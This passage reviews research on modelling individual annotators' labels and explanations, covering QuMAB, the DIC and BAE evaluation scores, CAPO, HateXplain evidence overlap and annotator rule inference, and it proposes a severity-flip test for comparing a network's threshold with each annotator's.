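*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) represents each annotator by a learned vector called a query. The query draws information from the patches of an image through attention, and a separate classifier predicts that annotator's label. The attention weights over the patches form a map for each annotator. The queries also exchange information, so the model can use similarities between annotators when labels are scarce.

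The researchers tested QuMAB on city photographs that ten people had rated for qualities such as happiness and safety, and on video clips that 13 people had labelled with emotions. It predicted 63% of the happiness ratings and 84% of the emotion labels correctly, compared with 58% and 80% for the best alternatives. On the emotion labels, its accuracy was 92% to 95% for the ten people who had each labelled about 1,000 clips, but 40% to 61% for the three who had each labelled over 5,000.

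Only examples support the claim that the maps explain people's judgements. For one photograph, the maps of five annotators centred on a dog, and those five had given higher happiness scores. The researchers suggest that differences in focus may have contributed to the scores. But they designed QuMAB on the assumption that annotators disagree because they focus on different things, and they did not record where anyone looked. The maps describe models of the ten annotators, and a model could predict a person's ratings from parts of the photograph that the person ignored.

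An experiment with a simplified version suggests that the attention maps also leave out much of what distinguishes the annotators. When the researchers replaced the separate classifiers with a single one, accuracy fell from 63% to 50% on happiness and from 84% to 61% on emotions. The classifiers turn the collected evidence into a label, and an attention map doesn't show this step, so two annotators could have identical maps and still get different predictions.

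### Two scores for models of several annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, proposed two scores for such models. The Difference of Inter-annotator Consistency (DIC) measures whether the predictions preserve the relationships between annotators. It starts from M, a table of Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators, and M′, the same table computed from the model's predictions for them:

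DIC = ‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖

The double bars mean squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the square root. A DIC of 0 means the model reproduces every kappa exactly.

Suppose kappa is 0.79 for Ann and Ben, 0.68 for Ann and Cho, and 0.63 for Ben and Cho. If a model predicts the majority label for everyone, all three values are 1 for its predictions. The errors are 0.21, 0.32 and 0.37, and each appears twice in the table. The DIC is 0.75/2.44, or 0.31. A model that predicted every label correctly would score 0, but so would one that swapped "hateful" and "not hateful" every time, because kappa does not depend on the labels' names. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using DIC together with accuracy.

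On the emotion clips, DIC (lower is better) was 0.23 for QuMAB, 0.53 for giving every annotator the majority label and 0.86 for random labels. On the happiness ratings, D-LEMA, which combines networks trained on different annotators, scored 0.62, worse than the 0.54 for giving every annotator the majority label.

Behavior Alignment Explainability (BAE) applies the same idea to explanations. It replaces the predicted kappas with S, a table of how similar the annotators' explanations are:

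BAE = 1 − ‖S − M‖ / ‖M‖

The researchers fill in S by averaging each annotator's attention maps over all images and computing the cosine similarity of the averages, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for maps with no overlap. They also compute a version from the model's internal features. QuMAB's attention maps scored 0.55 on the emotion clips and 0.31 to 0.57 on the city photographs.

BAE is based on the assumption that people who label alike also rely on similar evidence. Suppose Ed and Fay give every training post the same label, but Ed responds to slurs and Fay to attacks on a group. Their kappa is 1, so all four entries of M are 1. A model whose maps correctly showed no overlap between Ed's evidence and Fay's would have a BAE of 1 − 1.41/2, or 0.29, while a model whose maps wrongly showed the same evidence for both would have a perfect BAE of 1.

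Averaging the maps also discards which part of each image mattered. Two annotators who attend to different objects in every photograph can have the same average map if the objects tend to be near the centre. Neither score uses evidence that people marked. Zhang and colleagues mention eye-tracking as a possible source, but consider it too costly to scale.

The published scores also do not quite fit the formulas. A model that gives everyone the same labels and a model that gives everyone the same explanation both produce a table full of ones, so the DIC of the first and the BAE of the second should add up to 1. The reported figures add up to between 0.72 and 0.76, which suggests the researchers calculated at least one of the two scores differently.

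### Explanations in words

Some recent models generate a written explanation for each annotator instead of a map. Two studies from 2026 used VariErr, a set of about 500 natural language inference items for which four annotators wrote a reason for each label they gave.

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (*Fine-Grained Perspectives*, 2026) trained a classifier to predict each annotator's labels and a language model to write the reason for each label. One version of the language model received the classifier's probabilities as text. The other received the classifier's internal vector for that annotator and item, which ties the explanation more closely to the prediction. On average, the first version's reasons scored 51.0 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the annotators' own, and the second version's scored 53.4.

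The study reports label F1 scores of 92.3 and 93.9, compared with 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations, and attributes the improvement to the explanations. But training the language model left the classifier unchanged, so it can't have improved the classifier's predictions. The gain must come from something else, such as a difference from the earlier experiment or correct labels leaking into the evaluation. The test set had only 50 items, and the researchers did no significance tests.

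Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, first tested whether annotators explain themselves in recognisable ways. They turned each explanation into a vector, removed some of the information about the item, and trained a simple classifier to identify the writer. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when given a single explanation's vector and 96.4% when given the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. An annotator's habits are therefore stable, but a single explanation often doesn't reveal them.

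The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model's adjustable layers for each annotator. Their method, cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO), continues the training with pairs of human answers to the same item, so that the model learns to prefer the target annotator's answer to another annotator's. In VariErr, both answers in a pair have the same label, so the model has to learn from differences in the explanations.

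Another language model tested individual outputs by comparing each generated answer with the four annotators' real answers and picking the closest match. The table shows how often it picked the intended annotator when the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the answers. In the second dataset, annotators judge how closely two sentences paraphrase each other.

| Method | VariErr | Paraphrases |
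|---|---|---|
| No examples from the annotator | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Annotator's profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| CAPO | 32.8% | 56.0% |

CAPO helped, but the result on VariErr remained close to the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues warn that the training can exaggerate a person's recognisable habits, and that their measures reflect writing style as well as reasoning. Because these explanations come from a model of the person, a text that sounds like Cho's reasoning does not show that a separate moderation network classifies posts for Cho's reasons.

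### When the same evidence leads to different labels

HateXplain includes both the annotators' labels and the words they marked as evidence, so it can be used to test whether people who rely on the same evidence reach the same judgement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines posts on which the annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". For each pair of annotators, it divides the number of words both marked by the number that at least one of them marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of more than half, and some marked exactly the same words.

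The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference well within chance. On these posts, then, we can infer almost nothing about whether two people chose the same label from the fact that they relied on the same words. Similarly, a network whose map matches an annotator's marks may not have adopted that annotator's labelling. *Exploring the Trade-off* reports a related difficulty, and its main version of HateXplain leaves out the "offensive" class because the words marked for that class are confounded with those marked for hate speech.

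The study interprets the overlap as a sign that annotators read the same content but set different thresholds for hate speech, though it acknowledges that three annotators per post are too few to rule out errors. High overlap is also likely when a short post contains one obvious slur, since even a careless annotator would mark it.

A map can fail to reveal a classifier's threshold, as an example from logistic regression shows. Suppose two words of a post contribute 2.0 and 0.5 to the score z, and the bias b, the constant added to these contributions, is −3. Then z is −0.5, the probability of "hateful" is 0.38, and the classifier labels the post "not hateful". If b is −2 instead, the probability is 0.62 and the label is "hateful". The two classifiers have identical maps because the words contribute the same amounts in both.

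### Rules inferred from an annotator's labels

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developed a method that can represent such thresholds. It infers a readable set of rules from one annotator's labels, without asking for marks or reasons:

1. Build a list of concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition". The researchers used a language model to collect 483 of them from an existing dataset.
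2. Record which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the annotator's labels from these concepts.

One version of the classifier is a logistic regression whose weights cannot be negative, so a concept can only make a text look less safe. Another consists of rules such as "unsafe if concepts A and B are both present". Both versions treat a text as safe by default.

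In the logistic version, the constant b acts as the threshold. Suppose Ann and Cho give all concepts the same weights, but b is −4 for Ann and −2 for Cho. For a text whose weighted concepts add up to 3, the predicted probability of "unsafe" is 0.27 for Ann and 0.73 for Cho. The rules would show that they care about the same concepts, but that Ann needs more evidence to call a text unsafe.

The researchers validated the method on language models that acted as annotators. The inferred rules predicted over 80% of the labels, predicted how the annotators would respond to edited texts, and recovered differences the researchers had planted. When the researchers applied the method to people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, it pointed to misread instructions and differences in priorities between demographic groups.

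The result explains a simplified model of the annotator, but does not by itself explain a network trained on that person's labels. Since the method worked on language models, however, a developer could treat the trained network as another annotator, infer its rules and compare them with Ann's and Cho's. The comparison would depend on the list of concepts. Without an entry for sarcasm, the method could not find Cho's rule. Finding Ben's would require separate entries for using a slur and for quoting one, because quotation cannot count in a text's favour.

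### Finding where the prediction flips

A more direct way to compare thresholds is to vary the severity of a post and find where the network's label changes. This is a proposal, not an established test. The edited texts in Oesterling and colleagues' experiment are a related idea, but that experiment tested whether inferred rules predict an annotator's responses, not whether a network shares a particular person's threshold. A developer could proceed as follows:

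1. Write seven versions of a post, from mild to severe, keeping the target, topic and length the same.
2. Ask people who did not label the training data to rank the versions, and discard series on which they disagree.
3. Mix the versions with other posts and have each annotator label them, some of them twice.
4. Run the network on every version and note where its label changes.
5. Repeat this with several dozen series, and compare the network's average flip point with each annotator's.

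Suppose Cho calls a version hateful from severity 3 upwards, Ben from 5 and Ann from 6.

| Severity | Ann | Ben | Cho | Share "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | not | not | not | 0 |
| 3–4 | not | not | hateful | 1/3 |
| 5 | not | hateful | hateful | 2/3 |
| 6–7 | hateful | hateful | hateful | 1 |

If a network has learned these shares, its output crosses 0.5 between severities 4 and 5, where Ben changes his label. This happens because his threshold is the middle one, not because his labels had extra weight in training. Majority-vote training would give the same result. If the platform acts on any post with a probability above 0.3, the flip point moves to Cho's threshold without retraining. The test therefore shows which annotator's threshold a decision matches, but not whose labels produced it.

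Severity is hard to change without changing something else. If the label always flips when a particular slur appears, the network may be responding to that word alone, so some series should contain no slurs. Other series could vary only length or spelling, which should not change the label.

Separate series of sarcastic and plainly worded posts would test more specifically whether the network has learned Cho's standard. Cho may call a sarcastic post hateful at a lower severity than a blunt one. If the network's flip point is the same for both kinds of post, it has not learned that distinction, even if its average threshold equals Cho's.
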